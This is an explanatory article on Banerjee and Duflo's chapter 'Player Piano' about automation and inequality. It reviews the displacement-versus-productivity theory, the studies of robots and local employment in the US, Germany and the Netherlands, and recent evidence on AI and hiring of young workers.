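# "Player Piano": Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo's chapter on automation and AI

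## What does the chapter argue?

"Player Piano" is the seventh chapter (pages 227 to 262 in the first edition) of *Good Economics for Hard Times* (2019), a book for general readers by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo. It covers automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before, and the rise of inequality in rich countries since about 1980. Banerjee and Duflo think automation can do workers lasting harm, but they put much of the blame on decisions that people could make differently: which machines firms develop, how governments tax, and what companies pay their top executives.

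Banerjee and Duflo are professors at MIT who specialise in development economics, the study of how poor countries and people become less poor. They became known for randomised trials, which test an antipoverty programme by letting chance decide who receives it. With Sendhil Mullainathan they founded the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research network that runs such trials, and in October 2019 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with Michael Kremer of Harvard for this work. The book came out a month later. On publication day, MIT News' *Economics for hard times* reported that until recently the pair had seldom discussed subjects such as trade, immigration and automation.

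Banerjee and Duflo admit in the preface that, having "spent our lives studying poor people in poor countries", they had to read their way into many new literatures and might miss something. They went ahead partly because they were tired of watching the public debate get worse. The troubles of rich countries also looked familiar to them: people left behind by development, widening inequality, and governments that citizens did not trust. Critics had long faulted them for asking small questions, and the Center for Global Development's *Good Timing for Great Economists* (2019) noted that this book takes on some of the biggest. Because they were writing outside their specialty, nearly all the evidence in "Player Piano" comes from other people's research.

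Banerjee and Duflo contribute their own survey of ten thousand Americans, conducted in the autumn of 2018. The University of Chicago's business school had already put some of the same questions to its IGM Booth panel of about forty leading academic economists. Only a quarter of respondents trusted economists on economics. Respondents were also more likely than the panel to expect robots and artificial intelligence (AI) to cause widespread unemployment, and much less likely to think that the new wealth would be enough to compensate the losers. Banerjee and Duflo do not assume that their own profession is right in such disputes.

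The title comes from Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, published in 1952. A player piano plays itself from a recording. In the novel, as Portside describes it, machines record the hand movements of skilled workers and then repeat them without the workers, who must become second-rate machines or "wards of the machines". The hero, Paul Proteus, manages a factory in a United States where a third world war has fused the state with a handful of corporations and a rebellion is brewing. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), Vonnegut was criticizing the concentration of power behind the machines more than the machines themselves. The New York Times reviewer enjoyed the satire but left open whether Vonnegut was "a trustworthy prophet", according to Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis*. Banerjee and Duflo also cite a later Vonnegut novel, *God Bless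 You, Mr. Rosewater* (1965), in which a rich heir devotes himself to people for whom the economy has no use. They share Vonnegut's worry that people will lose their usefulness as much as the worry that they will lose their income.

The chapter has 87 endnotes, and the first 25 concern automation. Banerjee and Duflo begin with Vonnegut, then discuss forecasts of how many jobs machines could take, the long record of American growth and employment, a theory of how automation affects demand for workers, British wages during industrialisation, and estimates of how many jobs industrial robots have destroyed. They end this part with laws against dismissal and taxes on robots. The other 62 notes deal with trade unions, top incomes, finance, taxation, status and despair, and few of them concern technology. By this rough measure, the chapter appears to be at least as much about policy as about machines.

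### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The chapter's theory comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu, a colleague of Banerjee and Duflo at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo. Banerjee and Duflo cite the paper four times. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which has two opposite effects on the demand for workers.

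The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when a machine takes over their tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for workers elsewhere when automation lowers costs and raises spending. For example, a shop that pays less for its stock can cut prices, and its customers can spend what they save on a haircut or a new kitchen, which creates work for hairdressers and builders. The two effects do not necessarily balance.

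Acemoglu and Restrepo give more weight to new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. New tasks give people work and tend to raise the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. The productivity effect can bring jobs back without restoring that share. In this theory, the labour share falls when automation is fast and few new tasks are created, even while the economy grows.

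An example shows why the size of the saving matters so much. Ten workers cost a firm 10 each a year, or 100 in total. If a machine can do their work for 40 a year, the firm buys it and saves 60. If the only machine available costs 98 a year, the firm still buys it but saves only 2. In both cases, the savings reach customers or owners, who spend them, and half of this spending becomes wages for other workers at 10 each.

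| | Machine costs 40 | Machine costs 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that the machine replaces | 10 | 10 |
| Money saved | 60 | 2 |
| Jobs that the savings pay for elsewhere | 3 | 0.1 |
| Net loss of jobs | 7 | 9.9 |

Ten people lose their work with either machine, so the displacement effect is the same, but the productivity effect is thirty times larger with the cheap one. The machine that costs 98 is an example of so-so automation because it replaces workers but saves too little to create many jobs elsewhere. Even the cheap machine leaves a shortfall of seven jobs, which new tasks would have to fill.

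This arithmetic includes only the money saved and leaves out the people who build and maintain the machine. Counting them would narrow the difference, because some of the 98 would pay their wages. The conclusion still holds as long as making machines employs fewer people per unit of spending than the businesses where the savings would otherwise go.

In a later paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that mediocre technologies threaten employment and wages, not the "brilliant" ones that people tend to fear. Anwesha Das (2020), who reviewed *Good Economics for Hard Times* for the Reserve Bank of India, reports that the book also argues that automation that is not productive enough to generate other businesses and new jobs lowers employment and wages, above all in manufacturing and among workers with little education.

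The jobs that the productivity effect creates are also often in another town or trade, and displaced workers do not readily follow them. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention a mismatch between the skills that new technologies require and the skills that workers have, but Banerjee and Duflo have more to add from their own field. Banerjee told MIT News that people are reluctant to change their sector, their place and their life, a wider problem that he called "stickiness". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he and Duflo said that seven percent of Americans moved to another county in a typical year of the 1950s and that fewer than four percent do so now. Many workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition stayed where they were and eventually stopped looking for work. If workers whom machines replace do the same, even the three new jobs in the better case may go to other people.

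### British wages during industrialisation

Banerjee and Duflo draw on history to argue that long-run gains can miss a whole generation. They are answering the common reply that people have had such fears before and that mechanisation made Britain rich in the end, and they focus on how long the gains took to arrive. They cite Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills's 1994 estimates of British real wages (pay adjusted for prices) from 1750 to 1913. They also cite *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's disputed study of American slavery, which compared the diet and housing of enslaved people with those of free workers.

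Other historians' figures support them. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Feinstein adjusted British manual workers' earnings for unemployment, number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. That is at most about 0.2 percent a year, so slow that someone could work for forty years and hardly notice an improvement.

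Some workers did far worse than the average. The real wages of handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home until power looms undercut them, more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), a paper by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They call the collapse in weaving indisputable, although historians still argue about wages across the economy. They also quote the judgement that, by many estimates, the wider benefits took longer than an average working lifetime to arrive.

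In 2020, after Banerjee and Duflo wrote their chapter, Crafts returned to the economy-wide question he had studied with Mills. His *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* attributes the slow growth of wages to modest productivity growth, not to a collapse in labour's share of income. On this account, early machines raised output per worker slowly, which left little extra income for workers or owners to share.

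The pay records in *Unreal wages?* cast doubt on the older wage figures. Most estimates of annual income are based on daily wages, but nobody knows how many days a year labourers worked. A series based on workers paid by the year avoids that problem, and it indicates that the older estimates of incomes during the Industrial Revolution are too low.

These findings weaken the bleakest account of how the average worker fared, but they do not cast doubt on the weavers' losses or show that machines made most workers prosperous at once. The evidence best supports a narrower lesson, that a technology can ruin a particular trade for the rest of its members' working lives while the country slowly gets richer. That is a serious enough problem for policy, since the higher wages of 1880 came too late to help a weaver in 1820.

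### Private gain and social cost

The firm in the worked example acted rationally when it bought the machine for 98 instead of paying ten workers 100. But the workers' wages overstate what society saves when they stop working. If they find no other job, the firm has gained 2, but society has used 98 worth of materials and engineers' time on work that ten idle people could have done. This is excessive automation, which is profitable for the firm but a net loss for society.

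Banerjee made the point in a 2019 interview in The Business Standard, *Social benefit not same as private gain*, saying that nobody likes unemployment, "but private companies don't care", and that they will replace an employee whenever a machine is cheaper. The interviewer had asked about the book's complaint that most research and development goes into machine learning and other big-data methods, at the expense of more original inventions. Banerjee agreed that private incentives can steer research away from what society needs.

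Das gives two examples from the book. New equipment that helps patients recover at home after surgery saves money and creates jobs, while algorithms that approve insurance claims destroy jobs by taking over a task clerks already did. Market power may further encourage the kind of automation that destroys jobs. Drawing on the economist Thomas Philippon, Banerjee and Duflo told Fitch that a firm without serious rivals has less reason to innovate, and that when it does, it typically cuts labour costs. A machine's profitability is therefore poor evidence of its value to society, which gives governments a reason to consider measures such as a tax on robots. This doesn't prove that most automation is excessive.

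### From machines to top incomes

After robot taxes, Banerjee and Duflo turn to the wider rise in inequality, which is often blamed on technology. They cite several versions of that explanation. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz described a race between education and technology, in which skilled workers pull ahead in pay when schools turn out too few of them. David Autor and colleagues linked the falling labour share to "superstar firms", very productive companies that take a growing share of their industry's sales and pay a small share of their revenue in wages. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier attributed chief executives' pay to the growth of their companies, since a slightly better manager is worth much more to a larger firm.

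Technology cannot easily explain why inequality rose so much more in some rich countries than in others that had the same computers. Banerjee and Duflo accept, as Das reports, that technology may have held down low-skilled wages and widened the gap in average pay between giant companies and others. But they attribute the much sharper rise in inequality in the United States and Britain to enormous pay, unjustified by productivity, in finance and among chief executives. They note that finance's share of the economy grew little or even shrank in most of continental Europe in the 1990s and 2000s. They also cite research by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, which found that companies reward chief executives for luck most where shareholders' control is weak.

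Banerjee and Duflo treat taxes as an influence on high pay as well as a way to redistribute it. They told Fitch that tax rates on high incomes often reached 70 percent or more from the 1950s to the 1970s, so companies saw little point in paying exorbitant salaries that would mostly go to the government. Tax cuts under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher removed that restraint. Das objects that the evidence only hints at this mechanism. If Banerjee and Duflo are right, legislation caused a large part of modern inequality, and no change in the pace of automation would undo that part.

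The last dozen notes concern what inequality does to people who fall behind. Banerjee and Duflo cite research on how neighbours' earnings affect happiness and why people want platinum credit cards. They also cite surveys of how Americans and Europeans judge a poor child's chances of moving up, and Anne Case and Angus Deaton's work on rising death rates among middle-aged white Americans. The final note cites a paper on how import competition polarised American politics. By then the chapter has returned to Vonnegut's concern with people who feel they no longer count.

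## What do studies of industrial robots show about jobs and pay?

Banerjee and Duflo's main evidence that machines have already put people out of work is research on industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) compared places whose industries adopted many robots with places whose industries adopted few. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio (the share of working-age people who have a job) by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The chapter cites this working paper, but the journal version (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020), published after the book, has somewhat different numbers. Later research mostly agrees that robots hurt the workers whose tasks they take over, but economists still disagree about whether the total number of jobs falls.

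### Measuring a town's exposure

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that does physical factory tasks, such as welding or painting, without an operator. The definition excludes software and single-purpose machines such as looms and elevators. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, surveys robot suppliers every year and covers about 90 percent of the market. By its counts, the United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Carmakers use nearly 40 percent of the world's industrial robots.

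The federation counts robots by country and industry but not by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate where they went. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. For each zone they took every industry's share of local jobs, multiplied it by the increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry, and added up the results:

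exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × increase in robots per thousand workers)

Suppose that car plants added 30 robots per thousand workers, food factories added 5, and all other employers added none. A town with 20 percent of its jobs in car plants and 10 percent in food factories has an exposure of 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 5, or 6.5. A town with 1 percent in cars and 10 percent in food has an exposure of 0.8. Actual exposure is below 0.7 in many parts of the country and between 5 and 10 in parts of Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes. Acemoglu and Restrepo used job shares from 1970, before modern robots, so that the robots' effect on hiring could not distort the measure. They also checked where companies that install and program robots do business, and found more of them in the zones with high exposure.

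A simple comparison of these zones could still mislead, because firms sometimes buy robots in response to trouble. If a union wins a large pay rise, a carmaker may automate and cut staff at the same time, and a local recession can change both hiring and investment. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used European data, which in the 2020 version came from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all ahead of the United States in robot adoption. A pay dispute in Michigan cannot explain why Danish and Italian factories bought robots. If the same industries automated on both continents, the more likely reason is that robots had become better at those industries' tasks. They first predicted each zone's exposure to robots from the European figures, then related that predicted exposure to changes in local jobs and pay.

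This method fails if something else, most obviously Chinese competition, hit the same industries on both continents and also pushed them to automate. But the industries that adopted the most robots were not the ones that lost the most to Chinese imports, and their output grew, which would be odd for declining industries. Controlling for Chinese imports and the disappearance of routine jobs hardly changed the estimates.

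Exposed zones might also have been in decline long before the robots came. To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared each zone's exposure after 1990 with what had happened there between 1970 and 1990. The estimated effect on employment of one robot per thousand workers was 0.006 percentage points in the earlier period, effectively zero, and about −0.45 percentage points in the later one.

The car industry is a harder problem because its share of local jobs explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure between zones. Anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could therefore be mistaken for an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the two separately, the effects were similar, at −0.46 points for robots in car plants and −0.37 for robots elsewhere. Dropping the ten most exposed zones, including Detroit, made the estimated loss larger, though less precise. These results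 make it unlikely that the car industry's other problems explain the whole effect, but the estimate still depends on one industry much more than a sample of 722 zones would suggest.

### How many jobs does a robot cost?

If 60 percent of working-age people have a job, there are about 1,667 working-age people for every 1,000 workers. One more robot per 1,000 workers, which lowers the share of people with jobs by 0.18 percentage points, therefore eliminates 3.0 jobs (0.18 percent of 1,667). At the upper estimate of 0.34 points, the loss is 5.7 jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own range is 3 to 5.6 jobs.

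| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | 2017 working paper | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Local fall in employment-to-population ratio | 0.37 points | 0.39 points |
| Local fall in wages | 0.73% | 0.77% |
| Local jobs lost per robot | 6.2 | about 6 |
| National fall in employment-to-population ratio | 0.18 to 0.34 points | 0.2 points |
| National fall in wages | 0.25 to 0.5% | 0.42% |
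| National jobs lost per robot | 3 to 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Total jobs lost nationally | 360,000 to 670,000 | about 400,000 |

The local estimates barely changed between the two versions, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's preferred national estimate fell from 0.34 points to 0.2. They had changed the assumptions they used to turn the local estimates into a national figure.

Some of the local job losses may be temporary. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the study period to 2014, the effect on employment shrank by about 40 percent and the effect on wages grew by about 40 percent. They suggest that pay kept falling in the exposed towns and that some jobs came back as a result, so the towns would still be harmed through lower pay.

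Estimated by the same method, Chinese imports lowered local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did. Acemoglu and Restrepo say job losses from robots have been limited so far because the United States had few of them, and warn that the losses could grow. In one Boston Consulting Group scenario, the world's stock of robots would quadruple in the decade to 2025. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 estimates, that would lower the US employment ratio by one percentage point. They caution that such projections assume each additional robot has the same effect as earlier ones, which may not be true.

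### Who loses most?

Job losses were heaviest in the factories that use the most robots and among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the employment rate by 0.57 percentage points for men and 0.34 points for women. Wages fell mainly in the lower part of the pay distribution, though for workers without a college degree they fell across most of it.

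Acemoglu and Restrepo found no group in the exposed towns that clearly gained. They had expected people with master's degrees or doctorates to benefit, as such people often do from computers, but found no sign of it. Manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the local fall in employment. The rest came from businesses such as builders, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend.

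About three-quarters of the people left without work stopped looking for it, and claims for retirement and disability benefits rose. Few people moved away. When local employment fell by 2 percent, a shrinking population accounted for about a quarter of the fall. This is the "stickiness" that Banerjee described to MIT News. Because of it, the robot research fits the chapter's argument more closely than the job totals alone would suggest, since the loss of six local jobs per robot would matter much less if laid-off welders readily moved to growing towns.

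### From one town to the whole country

A comparison between places cannot by itself give a national total. If robots arrive in one of two equal-sized towns and its employment ratio falls by 0.4 points relative to the other's, several national outcomes are possible. The first town's ratio may have fallen by 0.4 points while the second's stayed the same. Or cheaper cars may have left people in the second town with more money to spend, raising its ratio by 0.2 points while the first town's fell by 0.2, with no net change nationally. Or the second town may have sold goods to the first and lost customers, so that the ratio fell by 0.6 points in the first town and 0.2 in the second.

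To estimate a national total from the difference between towns, economists have to make assumptions about how towns affect each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo got their upper figure of 0.34 points in 2017 from a model in which commuting zones trade goods, so that robots in one zone lower prices in all of them. For the lower figure, they counted only the jobs lost in the manufacturing industries that use many robots, and assumed that the local losses in shops and construction did not add to the national total.

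In 2020 Acemoglu and Restrepo added the local services to the model and let the profits from robots go to households across the country. They assumed that one robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by about 30 percent. They chose the values they could not observe, such as how readily people stop working when pay falls, so that the model reproduced the local estimates. This gave a national estimate of 0.2 points. They found that reasonable changes to these assumptions made little difference, but they still advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones.

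The assumed saving of 30 percent matters because a smaller saving would create fewer jobs elsewhere, as with the two machines in the earlier example. The model also leaves out new tasks. If those appear slowly, data that end in 2007 or 2014 would miss most of them.

### Other countries, other results

In *Robots at work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels used the same federation's counts to compare industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, lowered prices and did not significantly reduce total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. Their earlier summary for general readers, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), also reported that wages rose. *Robotisation, employment and industrial growth intertwined across global value chains*, which covers 2000 to 2014,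 similarly found that new robots raised industries' real output worldwide and had no statistically significant effect on the growth of industrial employment.

These findings conflict with the American ones less than they seem to. Graetz and Michaels studied mainly manufacturing industries, along with farming and utilities, whereas most of the jobs that disappeared from exposed American towns were outside manufacturing. A comparison between industries would miss a barber who closes because the car plant has laid off his customers. It would also miss new work in services, so it could make the effect of robots on total employment look either better or worse than it was.

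*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) provides a more direct test by applying Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to Germany, which had far more robots per worker than the United States. Across 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014, each additional robot was associated with a loss of about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and a gain of about 2 jobs elsewhere, mostly in firms that sell services such as cleaning, security and IT to other businesses. An earlier version, *German Robots*, circulated before the book came out. It found a loss of two manufacturing jobs per robot and also no fall in total jobs.

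The finding of no effect on total German employment is uncertain. The best estimate is a net gain of 0.3 jobs per robot, but even the narrower of the two margins of error that Dauth and colleagues report runs from a loss of nearly two jobs to a gain of about two and a half. The largest loss in that range is still smaller than the six jobs lost per robot in American towns. Some of the new service jobs may also be old factory jobs under another employer. If a carmaker replaces its own cleaners with a contractor's, manufacturing employment falls and service employment rises without any new work. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that automation may have encouraged this kind of outsourcing.

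The burden of adjusting to robots fell on different workers in Germany than in America. Germans already working in plants that used robots became more likely to stay with their employer, often in better-paid jobs with less routine work. Firms instead hired fewer young people, who started their careers in services or went to university. Older workers who lost their plant jobs also lost significant earnings and did not easily recover. Manufacturing losses were concentrated in regions where unions were weaker. Dauth and colleagues treat this as a hint that labour market institutions matter, but the comparison can't establish more than that because regions with strong unions differ in other ways too. The pattern is consistent with Banerjee and Duflo's view that how much harm a machine does depends on the rules around it.

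### Firms that grow while their rivals shrink

Most studies of individual firms find that those that adopt robots go on to employ more people. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) list research from France, Spain, Canada, Denmark and the United States in which adopters became more productive and hired more staff. They found the same pattern in their own data on Dutch firms from 2009 to 2020. Compared with similar firms, adopters produced about 15 percent more and employed about 4 percent more people, while their labour share fell by about 5 percentage points.

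But firms that adopt robots may grow by taking customers from their competitors. In an industry of four firms with 100 workers each, one firm might buy robots, cut its prices and grow to 104 workers, while the other three shrink to 98 each. The industry would then employ two fewer people, even though the adopter added four. Acemoglu and colleagues found that employment fell at Dutch firms whose competitors adopted robots. Growth at adopting firms is therefore weak evidence about total employment, and it is compatible with the losses in American towns.

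The Dutch records also track individual workers. After a firm adopted robots, pay fell by about 5.4 percent among workers whose tasks robots could do, such as those in routine manual jobs, and rose by about 3.4 percent among their colleagues. Much of this gap existed before the robots arrived, because firms that later automated were already hiring people with higher earning potential for the jobs that robots could not do. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared workers' pay with their own earlier pay, the loss shrank to about 1 percent and the gain to 1.5 percent. These effects are modest, but some workers clearly gained, unlike in the American towns.

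Acemoglu and colleagues also cite more favorable findings. French research found more jobs even for unskilled production workers, and Finnish research found that advanced equipment did not harm low-skilled workers. Both looked at broader categories of machinery than robots, and much of that machinery may help workers do their tasks rather than take them over.

The evidence for Banerjee and Duflo's concern for particular workers and places is stronger than the evidence for a national count of lost jobs. Robots have reduced factory work in several rich countries, and in the United States the towns exposed to them lost both jobs and pay for years. The claim that the United States lost about 400,000 jobs nationwide is plausible but depends on a model, and the German results show that a rich country can install many more robots without a clear fall in total employment.

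### From factory robots to software

These numbers are hard to apply to software. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their method to computers and other information technology, they found no loss of jobs or pay, and if anything a gain. That result may not hold in the future, because the computers of 1990 to 2007 often helped office workers do their jobs, while software that does whole office tasks on its own would be more like a robot than a spreadsheet.

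About two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that a shortage of these services kept robots expensive and limited productivity gains. A firm can copy a program to a thousand desks far more cheaply than it can install robots, which could displace workers faster but also produce the large savings that create work elsewhere.

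Software would also be harder to study in this way. Robots went mainly into a few industries that cluster in certain towns, so economists could compare Detroit with places that had few robots. But most towns have clerks, accountants and salespeople. If a program reached all of them in the same year, employment could fall nationwide with little difference between towns.

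## How well has its caution about AI forecasts held up?

Banerjee and Duflo distrusted forecasts, and on jobs their caution has held up well so far. AI has advanced well past what most forecasters of the 2010s assumed, yet American payroll data show no general loss of work. The clearest change is that firms hire fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can largely do. Economists disagree about how much of that drop AI has caused.

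### The forecasts of the 2010s

The chapter cites experts who disagreed about how much digital technology would change the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that digital machines were improving fast enough to transform it, which would make society richer and leave many workers behind. Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that computers had done much less for living standards than electricity, plumbing and the car, and he expected slow growth to continue.

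The endnotes also give two estimates of how much work could be automated. In 2015, consultants at McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do, but fewer than 5 percent of whole occupations. In 2018, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put 14 percent of jobs at high risk of automation and expected major changes in another 32 percent.

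McKinsey's two figures differ so much because most jobs combine many tasks. Radiology is the best-known example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, talk to other doctors and sign the reports.

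Even when a machine takes over much of a job, the number of workers depends on demand. If software did 40 percent of a radiologist's work, a hospital could read the same number of scans with 40 percent fewer radiologists, or keep them all and read two-thirds more scans. If cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order that many more, no radiologist would lose a job. An ageing population has also increased demand for scans.

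In 2017, the economists on the IGM Booth panel were divided over whether robots and AI would greatly increase long-term unemployment, but most agreed that the gains would be large enough to compensate the losers. The ten thousand Americans whom Banerjee and Duflo surveyed were more pessimistic on both points. An earlier study that Banerjee and Duflo cite suggests that such gaps are hard to close. Telling people that nearly all experts thought a trade agreement had made the average person better off raised agreement only from 46 to 51 percent.

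Banerjee and Duflo did not think that economists had earned much trust as forecasters. In the book's first chapter, they cite a calculation by The Economist that the International Monetary Fund's two-year-ahead growth forecasts between 2000 and 2014 missed by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about as bad as assuming 4 percent growth every year. Most academic economists, they write, "stay away from futurology".

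### What AI can do now

The OECD's estimate assumed that machines would struggle with dexterous physical work, creative thinking and social skills such as advising and persuading. On that assumption, jobs that required more education were generally safer. Much of the assumption no longer holds, because AI now writes software and reports, answers customers' questions and analyses data. The occupations most exposed to AI are now more likely than others to require a college degree.

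Progress was especially fast in programming. AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on a standard software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 percent a year later. By 2025, the best systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. AI agents now carry out long assignments on a computer with little supervision. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

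Brynjolfsson and McAfee were closer to the truth about the technology than people who expected little from computers. Gordon's doubts about economic growth are harder to dismiss. Acemoglu writes in a 2026 essay, quoted in IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), that several studies have found little productivity gain at most companies that adopted AI.

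### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson now leads some of the most closely watched research on how AI has affected employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do.

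Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the rest. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, when the earlier data ended.

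Part of the 19 percent gap for young workers comes from growth in less exposed work rather than lost jobs, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent. Employment across all ages rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as other workers their age.

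Firms adjusted by hiring less, much as German manufacturers did when they installed robots. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay hardly changed. This kind of harm is easy to miss because layoff counts don't include people who never get a first job.

The decline also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell where AI did the tasks, but employment was flat or rising where people worked with it, especially for workers over 40. One possible reason is that AI is better at knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, than at knowledge people gain through years of practice.

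### Did AI cause the gap?

Critics have proposed several other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argued that firms were hiring and firing very little, which is hardest on people who have yet to find a job. Brynjolfsson replied that whatever the cause is, it's not going away.

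Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, this time at firms they could follow from 2018. The table gives the difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds after the researchers allowed for each factor.

| Factor taken into account | Difference in growth (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
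|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing long after they peaked. Remote work explains little of it, and the gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are left out. Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for it, the estimate halves and the margin of error includes zero.

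That result has two possible explanations. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, which would affect exposed occupations because they employ many graduates. Or AI may be doing work that graduates are trained for, in which case controlling for education hides part of its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which supports the second explanation but does not prove it.

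Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. By November 2022, employment in exposed occupations had returned to roughly its earlier level relative to the others, so the later fall is not just a return to normal. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and AI-exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

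Other research is similarly mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain. But in October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists that June, half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Brynjolfsson himself said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

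These results are compatible because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. An 11 percent fall among the young workers in those occupations amounts to at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in national employment figures, even though it matters a great deal to people leaving college.

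### How long will the calm last?

Acemoglu, whose research supplies much of the chapter's theory, expects change to stay slow. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published in Chinese, he predicts that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. Firms must first reorganise themselves around the technology and solve "last mile" problems, the details that separate an impressive demonstration from a dependable service. The benefits of electricity took decades to appear for the same reason.

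He also cites speech recognition. In 1997 a program called Dragon NaturallySpeaking transcribed speech with 95 percent accuracy, but consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems. The comparison is useful, though AI is spreading much faster. Close to half of American workers use it, and Chicago Booth Review reports that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. The redesign of jobs and companies remains slow.

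Acemoglu also doubts what the technology can do. He told Fortune (2026) that current models cannot read the mood of a room or make non-obvious connections between fields, and that they fail where human judgement matters most. This is the weaker part of his case, since AI has repeatedly overcome limits that experts thought would last. His argument about organisations does not depend on these doubts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who expects jobs to change radically, makes the related argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

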